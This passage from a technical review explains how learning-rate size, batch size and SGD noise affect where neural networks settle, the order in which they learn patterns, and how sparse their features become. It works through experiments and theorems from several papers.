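But the predicted benefit is modest. In their final formula, the odds of ending in the flat valley are proportional to ν^((γ−1)/2), where γ is the curvature of the sharp valley divided by that of the flat one. With γ = 2, doubling the noise ν multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise an 80% chance of ending in the flat valley to 85%.

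Simulations of the model agreed with the theory. Yang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each setting, starting half in each valley, and took the time of the last switch between valleys as the freezing time. This measures freezing more directly than the loss threshold they used for real networks.

The escape formula assumes a small learning rate, and η enters it only as a multiplier of the noise. In the example, doubling η would give the same escape rate per unit of training time as halving B. The model therefore shows how a long phase at a high learning rate could help, but it gives no reason to prefer a high learning rate to a small batch. It also leaves out finite-step effects, so it can't be used to test for them.

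### Do learning rate and batch size play the same role?

Earlier, in 2017, *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* tested whether the ratio η/B determines where training ends up. It used four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among networks that fitted the training images almost perfectly, those with a higher ratio ended in flatter minima and did better on validation images. Settings with the same ratio gave similar validation accuracy.

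Experiments with cyclic schedules tested the ratio of learning rate to batch size more directly. One schedule repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate by a factor of five, and another did the same to the batch size at a fixed learning rate. After tuning, both reached 90.2% test accuracy with a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% for constant settings. The sharpness at the best validation score was 11.0 with a cyclic learning rate, 9.0 with a cyclic batch size and 19.5 with constant settings. So varying the noise was enough to get the benefit, even with a fixed learning rate.

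SGD noise also helped when some labels were wrong. The same paper replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones and trained networks until they had memorised them. Networks trained with a higher η/B were still more accurate on validation images, whether the higher ratio came from a larger learning rate or a smaller batch size.

The paper tested the equivalence by multiplying the learning rate and batch size by the same factor, starting from 0.1 and 50. Accuracy curves matched for small factors but separated for large ones, and the mismatch was greater with a smaller training set. Finite-step effects should appear at large factors, though large batches also make the assumptions about noise less accurate.

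If the noise covariance equals the Hessian H, the theory behind the ratio of learning rate η to batch size B predicts that the loss averages (η/4B) tr H above its value at the minimum, where tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found numerically that this relationship may not hold outside the special case for which it was derived. A more general version, with the Hessian and the gradient covariance as separate factors, held up. In deep linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the maximum diffusion from noise grew roughly in proportion to both η and 1/B, but only for learning rates up to 0.01.

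Xing and colleagues argue that the learning rate and the batch size affect training differently. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without momentum and measured the loss on the full training set at ten points along the line between the parameters before and after each update. The loss usually dipped in the middle, as if each update jumped from one wall of a valley to the other. They call the lowest point on the line the valley floor, and define the height of training as the average loss at the two ends minus the loss at the floor.

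| Epoch | Height at η = 0.1 | Height at η = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0102 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0050 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0.0104 | 0.0035 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 2.3 |

The valley floor rose and fell from one SGD update to the next. Xing and colleagues propose that a high learning rate keeps training above these bumps, while small batches make it travel further along the valley. In support of the second claim, successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions under full-batch descent but were much less opposed with small batches. Changing the learning rate had no significant effect on this angle. After 40 updates, SGD had also moved further from its starting point (a distance of 1.7) than full-batch descent had (1.4).

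Part of the height result follows from how height is measured. An update of length s that crosses a parabola of curvature a symmetrically has a height of as²/8. If the gradient stays the same, doubling the learning rate doubles s and so quadruples the height on any parabola. Some of the measured ratios are above four and some are below. The measurements also varied only the learning rate, while the formula (η/4B) tr H predicts that halving the batch size would raise the average loss as much as doubling η.

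Distance is not a reliable sign of useful exploration either. When Xing and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch descent, training travelled much further than under SGD, but the loss got stuck and validation accuracy was worse than with no noise.

Xing and colleagues counted how many SGD updates crossed a barrier, meaning a point on the line between the old and new parameters where the loss is higher than at both ends. Of the 450 updates in an epoch, none crossed a barrier in epochs 1 and 10, five did in epoch 25 and 13 did in epoch 100. Most of these barriers were small compared with the loss at the time.

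This is hard to reconcile with frequent jumps over ridges early in training, which is when Yang and colleagues found that the endpoints were changing, but it doesn't rule out a slower climb over many updates. Xing and colleagues also expected runs at a small learning rate to meet and cross the bumps on the valley floor, but found that they did not. They suggest that training probably finds other directions where it can continue without crossing a barrier. If so, the bumps may not obstruct small-rate training much.

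### When do larger networks settle in one region?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how far into training sampling noise can still change the outcome in larger image classifiers. They trained a network for k updates, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of images and different augmentation. They measured the error along the straight line between the two trained networks' weights. They counted the networks as linearly connected if this error rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

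When the copies separated at the start of training, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in all the larger networks. Copies that separated later ended up linearly connected. The table shows how far into training this later separation happened and when the schedule first lowered the learning rate. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

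| Network and dataset | Linearly connected after | First learning-rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training | 51% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 51% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | gradual decay |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 33% |

In the three networks with stepped schedules, copies could separate well before the first learning-rate cut and still end in the same linearly connected region, so lowering the learning rate can't be what determines the region. When the copies separated, ResNet-20 still misclassified about 25% of training and test images, so it was far from the low training loss that Yang and colleagues use to mark freezing. The ImageNet figures are less firm because they use test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle within the range that Frankle and colleagues examined.

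Copies made late in a run have less training left in which to separate, which could make them look more stable than they are. Frankle and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a longer noisy phase. Each copy went through the whole schedule again, including the full period at the high learning rate. The results were indistinguishable from those of the first experiment. Two copies could cross into another basin together, but independent noise would be unlikely to push both the same way.

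The weights still move a long way within the connected region during training. ResNet-20 copies separated 3% of the way through training ended up more than half as far apart as the distance a network travels over all of training. A long phase at a high learning rate can therefore change the final network substantially without moving it over a ridge in the loss.

Before the region is settled, training looks more like it is extremely sensitive to small changes than like it is escaping from a minimum. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on the same mini-batches, after slightly changing the parameters of one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the trained networks. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Since the pairs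 separated even with identical sampling noise, early divergence between runs is not evidence that noise has carried training over a barrier.

Kwok and colleagues also found that training was less sensitive with larger batches and a longer warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate from a low value. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) reports that warm-up considerably lowers the barrier between runs. These results fit the idea that noise and a high learning rate widen the range of possible outcomes, but they concern only the first few percent of training, not the long phase that follows.

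Results on MNIST are mixed. The small digit classifier that Frankle and colleagues trained was stable to sampling noise from the start, whereas Yang and colleagues found separate basins when training on 1,000 digits. The training set size, optimiser and noise level all differed, so whether separate basins exist may depend on the training set-up as much as on the task. Yang and colleagues also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but their main evidence comes from their small digit network.

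The measures also differ. In full-sized networks, Frankle and colleagues saw no relationship between linear connectivity and the number of images that two copies classified differently. Yang and colleagues found a link between overlapping errors and barriers in their own network, but overlap may be a poor guide to whether two copies of a larger network share a basin.

### Are the basins really separate?

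Two minima can lie in the same basin even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them, because a curved path may go round it. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) looked for such paths between networks trained with different settings. One end of each path was a reference network trained with a batch size of 100 and a stepped learning-rate schedule. The network at the other end was trained with a change such as a batch size of 4,000, a linearly falling learning rate or a different optimiser. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) reports that the method for finding connecting curves was robust to these changes.

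Kwok and colleagues note that theory and experiments suggest that most or all minima may be joined by curved paths of low loss. They still use straight lines, partly because averaging the parameters of two networks works only when the line between them has no barrier. They also realigned the neurons to check whether the barriers came only from a different neuron ordering. This did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

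If most minima are connected, a network could reach a flatter one by drifting along a curved valley floor, as in the catapult example, without crossing a barrier. The escape formula would then not give the time needed, which would depend on how fast training drifts rather than on the height of a barrier. Noise could still speed up the drift, and a longer noisy phase could still help.

Accuracy figures from Frankle and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a high learning rate arises after training has settled into one connected region. Their VGG-16 reached 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 91.7% at 0.01. A third version, which raised the rate gradually to 0.1 over the first 30,000 of 63,000 updates, reached 93.4%. Its rate was only about 0.003 after 1,000 updates, when the standard network had settled. Warm-up makes training more stable, so this version probably settled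 at least as early, yet it gained most of the benefit of the high rate. For this network, the high learning rate seems to help mainly through movement within one connected region.

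## Does a large learning rate change the order in which patterns are learned?

In the VGG-16 runs of Frankle and colleagues, a high learning rate raised accuracy even when it was introduced after training had probably settled into one region. It might do so by changing the order in which a network fits different kinds of pattern. Li, Wei and Ma propose that this explains why the run that starts at a low rate leads until annealing and then falls behind. In their account, the network trained at a low rate quickly finds a convenient way to fit most training examples, and then learns little else from them.

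### A noisy pattern and a memorisable one

Li, Wei and Ma construct a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has two parts of d numbers each, and either or both can contain a pattern that identifies the label.

The first part can carry a noisy pattern, which is a random vector. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the vector lies. A linear classifier can fit this pattern, but learning it takes many examples because random variation in all d dimensions hides the direction that matters.

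The second part can carry a memorisable pattern, in which it points in one of three nearly identical directions, z − ζ, z or z + ζ, where ζ is much shorter than z. The label is +1 for the middle direction and −1 for the outer two. No linear classifier can separate the middle direction from both outer ones, but two hidden ReLU units can. A few examples are enough to learn the pattern because it has only three directions.

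Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training examples carry only the noisy pattern, 2,000 carry only the memorisable one, and 6,000 carry both. The two networks then learn from different numbers of examples:

| Initial learning rate | Examples used for the noisy pattern | Examples used for the memorisable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, then annealed | 8,000 | 2,000, after annealing |
| Small | 2,000 | 8,000 |

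Learning the memorisable pattern from 2,000 examples does little harm to the network trained with a large learning rate, but the network trained with a small one loses three quarters of its data for the pattern that needs the most data.

The small-rate network learns almost nothing from the noisy pattern in the 6,000 mixed examples because of how the loss function weights examples. Under logistic loss, the gradient from an example with label y and network output f is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(yf)). This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero, but only 0.007 once the memorisable pattern has brought yf to 5. From then on, the noisy pattern in the same example has almost no influence on the weights.

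### What the theorems prove

The theorems concern a very wide two-layer ReLU network with weight decay, in which only the first layer is trained. Let p be the share of the N training examples that carry only the noisy pattern, and let κ = √(d/N), where d is the number of dimensions. Li, Wei and Ma set p to about κ²/2, so only about d/2 examples carry just the noisy pattern, which is too few to find the right direction.

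In Theorem 3.4, training starts at a large rate η₁ and switches to a much smaller rate η₂ when the training loss falls to just above q log 2. Here q is the share of examples with only the memorisable pattern, and log 2 is the loss of a network that outputs zero. At the switch, the network can therefore fit all examples except the memorisable-only ones, on which it still performs at chance. It fits those after the switch, and its final test error is at most of order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor.

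By Theorem 3.5, a network trained at the small rate throughout reaches a training loss at least as low, but its test error is at least of order p, because it misclassifies a constant fraction of the test inputs that carry only the noisy pattern. With 100 training examples per dimension, κ is 0.1 and p is 0.005. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the bounds on test error are then of order 0.05% for the large initial rate and 0.5% for the small rate.

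A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer pointed out that the result seems to need a small share of noisy-only examples, since otherwise the small-rate network could learn the noisy pattern from those alone. The 20/20/60 split is much less extreme than the case in the theorem. The error bound for the noisy pattern shrinks roughly as √(d/n) with n examples, so cutting n from 8,000 to 2,000 would only double it.

### Why noise delays the memorisable pattern

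A ReLU unit is on when its weighted input is positive and off otherwise. To tell z from its neighbours, the network needs units that are on for z + ζ or z − ζ but off for z, so the boundary between on and off must fall in the tiny gap between z and that neighbour.

The training algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise, with variance τ² per weight, to every gradient, so the weights wander and the units near the gap keep switching. By a rough estimate, this noise balances weight decay of strength λ when the random part of each weight has a variance of about ητ²/(2λ). If r is the length of ζ relative to z, a boundary then drifts out of the gap after about r²/(2ηλ) updates, and in that time the gradient can change the output by only about r²/(2λ). With the values of r and λ in the theorem, this change is close to zero in high dimensions. At a learning rate 100 times smaller, from the same starting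 weights, the boundary stays in the gap 10,000 times as long, and the gradient can change the output 100 times as much.

The estimate agrees with a bound in the proof. Let g be the part of the output that comes from the memorisable pattern. Fitting the three labels requires

g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z)

to be clearly negative, whereas for a linear function it is zero. Li, Wei and Ma prove that at the large rate its size stays below order r²/λ, up to logarithmic factors, until after the switch to the small rate.

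Whichever units the noise switches on, the same change to the weights gives a good linear classifier for the noisy pattern. The proof treats training as gradient descent on a convex problem that keeps changing but always has the same good solution, and shows that gradient descent finds that solution.

After annealing, the noise switches only a small fraction of the units, of order √(η₂/η₁). If the learning rate is cut a hundredfold, this is about 10%, ignoring constants. The network therefore keeps its classifier for the noisy pattern, and the boundaries stay still long enough for it to fit the memorisable pattern.

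Later work supports parts of this argument. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) shows that the speed at which activation patterns change depends on the learning rate relative to the size of the weights, so a high rate may switch few units on or off if the weights have grown. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studies a simple two-layer network trained on two tasks in sequence. With small learning rates, the network preserved features from the first task while still fitting the second, but large rates caused substantial forgetting.

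### The theorem is about noise

The theorem models sampling noise by adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to the full-batch gradient, without using mini-batches. From given starting weights, the estimate above depends on the learning rate η and the noise variance τ² only through their product, ητ². If τ² is inversely proportional to the batch size B, this product is proportional to the noise scale η/B. The theory therefore offers a mechanism by which noise could help, but does not show that the learning rate matters apart from noise.

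It does not depend on finite-step effects either. The proof requires the "large" learning rate to be at most of order κ²p²q³. In the example with κ = 0.1, this is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, up to a constant, and steps that short cannot overshoot in this network.

Li, Wei and Ma also prove that training with a small learning rate can have the same guarantee as training with a large rate and annealing. In Theorem E.1, training keeps the small rate throughout but adds noise to the inputs of the ReLU units and later removes it. They describe noise before the activations as a key regularisation mechanism of SGD.

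They tried this remedy on a WideResNet16 trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Adding noise before every ReLU layer raised the small-rate network's validation accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%. The large-rate network reached 90.41%, so the noise closed about 86% of the gap, though in a single trial. The noise began with a standard deviation of 0.2, which shrank by 0.5% at every iteration. If an iteration is one update, the standard deviation fell below 1% of its initial value after about 920 updates, long before the large-rate run first cut its learning rate at epoch 60. Brief noise early in training may therefore be enough to provide most of the large rate's benefit.

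Other kinds of noise can also change what a network learns. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses gradient descent that randomly flips labels during training. At first, the network's response to the shared signal and its memorisation of individual examples both grow exponentially. Later, the flipped labels stop memorisation from growing, while the response to the signal continues to grow.

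### Hiding a memorisable patch in photographs

To test whether the learning order could reverse in a practical network, Li, Wei and Ma added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to the centre of CIFAR-10 images. The patches were slight, class-dependent variations on one random pattern. Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 came up in training, it appeared as a patch alone with probability 0.2 and as a photograph with a patch otherwise. About 20% of the training inputs were clean photographs, 16% were patches alone and 64% were photographs with patches.

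All runs lasted 60 epochs. The large-rate run started with a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30, while the small-rate runs used 0.004 throughout. One of the small-rate runs also had noise added before the activations for the first 30 epochs.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Large rate, annealed | 87.61% | 95.35% |
| Small rate with noise | 81.36% | 94.43% |
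| Small rate | 69.89% | 92.83% |

The small-rate network learned the patch almost immediately, while the other two networks learned it only after the learning rate or the noise was annealed. The small-rate network reached 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% when trained on the full clean dataset.

The earlier runs on only 10,000 clean images, where the small rate gave 65%, help explain this drop. In the patch experiment, the small-rate network's result was much closer to that 65% than to its result for 50,000 images, as we would expect if it learned little about photographs from the images with patches. The large-rate network reached 87.61%, close to its 90% on the full clean dataset.

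The experiment shows that changing the learning rate can reverse the order in which patterns are learned, but Li, Wei and Ma tuned the patches so that networks trained at the two rates would learn them differently. The large rate also scored 11 points higher on 10,000 clean images, which had no patch to memorise. Learning order could explain that gap only if ordinary photographs contain memorisable patterns of their own, which this experiment cannot establish.

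### Complex patterns and noisy data

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a related explanation, in which a large initial rate keeps the network from memorising noisy data and lowering the rate lets it learn complex patterns. Fitting this noisy data is overfitting, whereas what Li, Wei and Ma call a noisy pattern is useful but hard to pick out.

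You et al. built a dataset with ten classes. Half of the examples contained simple patterns, with ten variants per class, and half contained complex patterns, with 100 variants per class. The simple and complex patterns went into different input channels of a WideResNet. The network learned the simple patterns quickly at the high learning rate, and most of the jump in accuracy after each cut in the learning rate came from the complex patterns.

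This alone does not make the high rate useful, because a constant small rate did about as well. But when 10% noisy data was added, the network that started at a high rate memorised less of it and did better on the complex patterns than the network with a constant small rate.

Real images are not labelled as simple or complex, so You and colleagues used an indirect test, reasoning that complex patterns should be less useful on other datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with two cuts in the learning rate, saved the network at the end of each stage, and tested its features on four other image collections. For each stage, they divided the gain in accuracy on the other collection by the gain on ImageNet. With the features held fixed, this ratio fell from 0.37 in the second stage to 0.33 in the third on a collection of everyday objects. On sketches, it fell from 0.02 to −0.06, meaning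 that the last stage slightly reduced accuracy there. The trend fits the explanation, but the comparison did not include a run without cuts, and features might become more specialised with longer training whatever the learning rate.

If a high learning rate cannot learn the complex patterns, continuing at that rate after the loss levels off should not help. You et al. tested this with a rule that automatically cut the rate at that point. The rule shortened ImageNet training from 90 epochs to 81 and reached 75.91% accuracy, compared with 75.80% for the 90-epoch run.

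In their full-batch runs, lowering the learning rate made almost no difference to training loss or test accuracy, regardless of when they did it. This seems to suggest that the benefit of annealing depends on sampling noise, but even a slight increase in the rate made training diverge, so these runs never had a large-rate phase to compare with. Geiping and colleagues later kept full-batch training stable at high rates by raising the rate gradually and clipping the gradient.

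### The order can change without noise

Li, Wei and Ma regard non-convexity as crucial to the effect of learning order. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, gives a counterexample with two parameters and no noise. Each input contains one of two equally common features, and the training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, two of them contain one feature and the third contains the other. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors in the corresponding parameters, then

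training loss = ⅔δ₁² + ⅓δ₂²

test loss = ½δ₁² + ½δ₂²

Training stops when the training loss reaches a small value ε. At a small learning rate, the error δ₁ shrinks faster than the error δ₂, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from δ₂ and the test loss is close to 1.5ε. At a learning rate of 1.5, each update multiplies δ₁ by 1 − 1.5 × 4/3 = −1 and δ₂ by 1 − 1.5 × 2/3 = 0, so δ₁ changes sign at every step without shrinking, while δ₂ disappears in one step. After the learning rate is lowered, δ₁ shrinks until the training loss reaches ε, and the test loss is then 0.75ε.

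The large learning rate reverses the order in which gradient descent fits the two parameters, which halves the test loss. This improvement depends on stopping early, since both runs would otherwise reach the same perfect solution. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) also finds that large rates help plain gradient descent in a convex setting.

The learning rate can also determine whether a neural network learns a feature at all. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) studies units with a non-zero bias, which activate only when their input passes a certain level. In simplified two-layer networks, gradient descent fails to learn such units below a critical learning rate, which is 8π/d² in one classification task. The runs compared all had the same total training time ηt (learning rate times number of steps), so too little training does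 not explain the failure at small rates.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, prove a result closer to that of Li, Wei and Ma. In their task, every example contains a weak signal and most also contain a much stronger one. They compare the weak signal to the shape of an object and the strong one to the background. With a small learning rate, a two-layer network fits the strong signal but barely learns the weak one, so its predictions are no better than chance on new examples without the strong signal. With a large rate, the output keeps oscillating around the correct value, and the network learns the weak signal too.

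A version with one hidden unit and one training example shows why the swings help. Let a and b be the unit's responses to the strong and weak signals, and let the target output be 1. While b is small, the output f is close to a², and gradient descent gives

aₜ₊₁ = (1 + c(1 − fₜ)) aₜ

bₜ₊₁ = (1 + cs(1 − fₜ)) bₜ

Here c is proportional to the learning rate, and s is the squared strength of the weak signal relative to the strong one. If c is small, a rises until the output is correct, and then learning stops. With s = 0.04, which matches the signals in Lu and colleagues' simulation, a hundredfold rise in a increases b by only 20%.

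If c = 1.2, the output eventually alternates between 0.53 and 1.30. The response a rises by 56% in one update and falls by 36% in the next, returning to its starting value. The rise requires a larger error than the fall, so the output is 0.47 too low before the rise but only 0.30 too high before the fall. These errors do not cancel for the weak signal, so b grows about 46-fold over 1,000 updates.

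This mechanism does not require random sampling. Lu and colleagues run through the examples one at a time in a fixed order, and with a single example their method is plain gradient descent. They do not prove that the swings occur, but assume in their theorem that the output on every example with the strong signal stays at least a fixed distance from its target. Their simulation of feature learning used only 16 artificial examples, though *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large rates also increase the use of core features in image classifiers.

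In both theories, the small-rate network removes its error too quickly by relying on one convenient pattern. Noise prevents this in one theory and overshooting prevents it in the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, suggest that noise and overshooting can work together. They attribute spikes in the training loss to catapults, and find that catapults bring the features a network uses closer to those that matter for the task. This happened with both full-batch and mini-batch training, but smaller batches produced more catapults and better test performance.

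### Does a large rate always delay memorisation?

Diffusion models give further evidence that large learning rates can prevent memorisation. These models learn to remove noise from corrupted data, and a perfect solution to their training problem would only reproduce the training examples. In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) prove for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks that SGD cannot settle arbitrarily close to this solution if the learning rate is large enough. When the data are only slightly corrupted, the memorising function bends very sharply about midway between neighbouring training points, which makes its minimum unstable at large learning rates. The proof also works for gradient descent without sampling noise, so Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to the learning rate itself. Lowering the rate weakens this restriction, so annealing could make memorisation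 possible again, although the theorem does not cover that case.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) provides similar evidence. Models trained at a constant learning rate did not fully reach the solution that the paper's theory predicted, which in some cases was to memorise the training tasks. Annealing the learning rate could bring them closer to it.

Other results do not fit this pattern. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), raising the learning rate of a diffusion model made it learn the underlying rule sooner and also memorise its training data sooner, but at a rate of 10⁻³ it did neither. *TRAP* (2026) compared language models that fitted a collection of essays equally well, and found the least memorisation at the smallest learning rate. The paper suggests, without testing it, that a larger step stores more of an example's details before updates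 on other examples can erase them. The theorem of Li, Wei and Ma does not rule this out, because it concerns a pattern that the network can fit only with a precise arrangement of active units, and a model may be able to memorise an essay without such an arrangement.

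## Does a large learning rate lead to simpler or more robust features?

The order in which a network learns patterns can affect which features it ends up relying on, and how many. Features here are the quantities its hidden units compute from an input. Some papers argue that a large learning rate leaves a network with fewer features, and others argue that it favours features that still work when the data change. Much of the evidence comes from the plateau in the training loss that a large rate often produces.

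### Shrinkage while the loss hovers

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 at a large learning rate. Its loss quickly levelled off and stayed roughly constant until the rate was lowered, which the paper calls loss stabilisation. Although the loss was not falling during this plateau, a longer plateau led to better final accuracy. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the rate and schedule.

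The loss can hover in a model with one parameter θ. The model's output for an input x is xθ², the target is x, and SGD uses one example at a time. At the minimum θ = 1, the loss on a single example has curvature 2x², so the minimum is unstable when η exceeds 1/x². The paper proves that if η is slightly above this limit for every example, training neither converges nor diverges. The loss stays between two fixed levels, and θ eventually jumps across the minimum at every update.

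An SGD update on one example is equivalent to a full-batch update with randomly shifted labels. The variance of these shifts is proportional to the current loss, so sampling noise persists as long as the loss does. At a small learning rate, a network that can fit every example soon reaches a low loss, and most of this noise disappears.

On a diagonal linear network, persistent noise removes weights that the network does not need. This model predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, but each weight is a product uv of two trainable parameters. Suppose the prediction for an example is too high by r, and let ε = ηrx for one of its inputs x. The SGD update is then

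u + v → (1 − ε)(u + v)

u − v → (1 + ε)(u − v)

For an irrelevant input, ε is positive about as often as it is negative. A pair of updates, one of each sign, multiplies both quantities by 1 − ε², so they and the weight uv shrink. If ε is ±0.3, 100 pairs reduce both quantities to 0.008% of their original size. With a tenth of the learning rate and the same errors, ε is ±0.03, and even 1,000 pairs leave 41%. For an input that matters, the errors push the weight back up whenever it becomes too small. Averaging over a mini-batch of B examples divides the variance of ε by B, so the shrinkage per unit of training time depends on the noise scale η/B.

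The paper tested this on 80 examples with 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. At a large learning rate, the training loss hovered around 0.03. The rate was cut after 10%, 30% or 50% of training, and later cuts gave fewer non-zero weights and a lower test loss.

### Full-batch training on the same model

Large steps can make the loss hover even without sampling noise, and ε then changes sign too. But in the paper's full-batch gradient descent runs on this model, the weights were much less sparse and the test loss did not improve.

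Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, explain the difference. They prove that if the parameters start small, both methods end near the solution that fits the training examples with the smallest value of

Σ cᵢ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight on input i. If all the cᵢ are equal, this penalty favours sparse solutions. Each update raises cᵢ by about ½ε², so the penalty becomes heavier on inputs with large gradients.

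Suppose there are 20 training examples with independent Gaussian inputs, and only three of the inputs affect the output, each with a true weight of 1. At the first update, the expected squared gradient for a single example is 5 for a relevant input and 3 for any other. For the full batch, the figures are 1.2 and 0.15. Full-batch training therefore raises the penalty eight times as much on the relevant inputs as on the rest, while SGD raises it much more evenly. In experiments with data of this kind, Even and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved SGD's test loss but worsened that of full-batch training. Both effects were strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverged.

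Their theorem covers discrete updates at large rates, whereas explanations based on differential equations usually assume tiny ones. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) partly removes that limitation by deriving a stochastic differential equation that tracks SGD at a fixed large rate when the network has many inputs. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and a fresh example at every update, so it does not cover repeated passes through a training set. The paper leaves to later work the question of which solution SGD tends to reach.

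### Sparser activations in deep networks

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* conjectures that noise has a similar effect in deep networks, where it would switch off units not needed to fit the data. The paper measures the average share of a layer's units that are active for an input, counting units with almost identical activity as one. In DenseNets trained on three image datasets without weight decay, this share was typically 50–60% near the output at small learning rates and 10–20% at large ones. The share kept falling during the plateau. In a basic set-up on CIFAR-100, test error was 60% at a small rate and 35% at a large one.

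The lower error need not come from using fewer features. In a ResNet-18 trained at a small rate, the filters in the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting values, so the network may have done badly because it had learned few useful features. The paper leaves open whether sparsity causes better generalisation on natural images.

A large learning rate can also simplify a network too much. In one run on a one-dimensional task with 12 training points, an even higher learning rate left the network unable to fit all the points after the rate was lowered.

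### Noise that makes neurons vanish or merge

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, apply the same idea to whole neurons. They study invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, then the gradient for those weights is zero on every example, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

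Noise can draw training towards such a set even when the average gradient points away from it. Suppose each update multiplies the distance from the set by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average distance grows by 10% per update, but one update of each kind multiplies it by 0.96, so it typically shrinks. In one dimension, let h be the curvature of the loss at the set, and let the gradient noise of a single example be s times the distance from the set. The set attracts training if

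h + ηs²/(2B) > 0

When h is negative, the set is a local maximum of the loss, but enough noise can still keep SGD there. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes this easier. In many dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for this to happen.

They connect this to generalisation through a two-layer linear network trained on noisy data, in which the weaker patterns are mostly noise. The network learns a pattern only if its strength exceeds ηζ²/2, where ζ is the amplitude of the gradient noise. If ηζ² is 0.4 at the high learning rate, the network learns a pattern of strength 1, but its response to one of strength 0.1 typically shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.2) per unit of training time. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, that response grows by a factor of e^(0.16) per unit. Regaining its original size takes 1.25 times as much training time as the high-rate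 phase lasted, and 12.5 times as many updates. If the high-rate phase was long, training may end before the response recovers.

Chen and colleagues tested this prediction with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet on CIFAR-100, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times. Although loss and accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 updates, later cuts still led to higher final accuracy. By the time of those later cuts, the networks had fewer independent neurons, meaning neurons that had neither vanished nor merged with others.

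Weight decay may explain part of this. The runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, so over 10,000 updates, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to 0.7% of its size at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 61% at 0.01. It would shrink the difference between two similar neurons in the same way. The batch-size results also raise doubts about a pure noise explanation. Under the condition above, halving B is equivalent to doubling η, yet changes in batch size had complex effects on the number of independent neurons. However, adding random label errors at a fixed learning rate also strengthened the collapse, as would be expected if noise contributes to it.

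### Shortcuts and the examples that break them

A network with few features may still rely on the wrong one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* studies spurious correlations, which link a feature to the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of training images. In another, each CIFAR-10 photograph is paired with a handwritten digit that matches the photograph's class 90% of the time. In the test images, neither the colour nor the paired digit predicts the class. The patch in the experiment of Li, Wei and Ma was also a shortcut, but it never indicated the wrong class.

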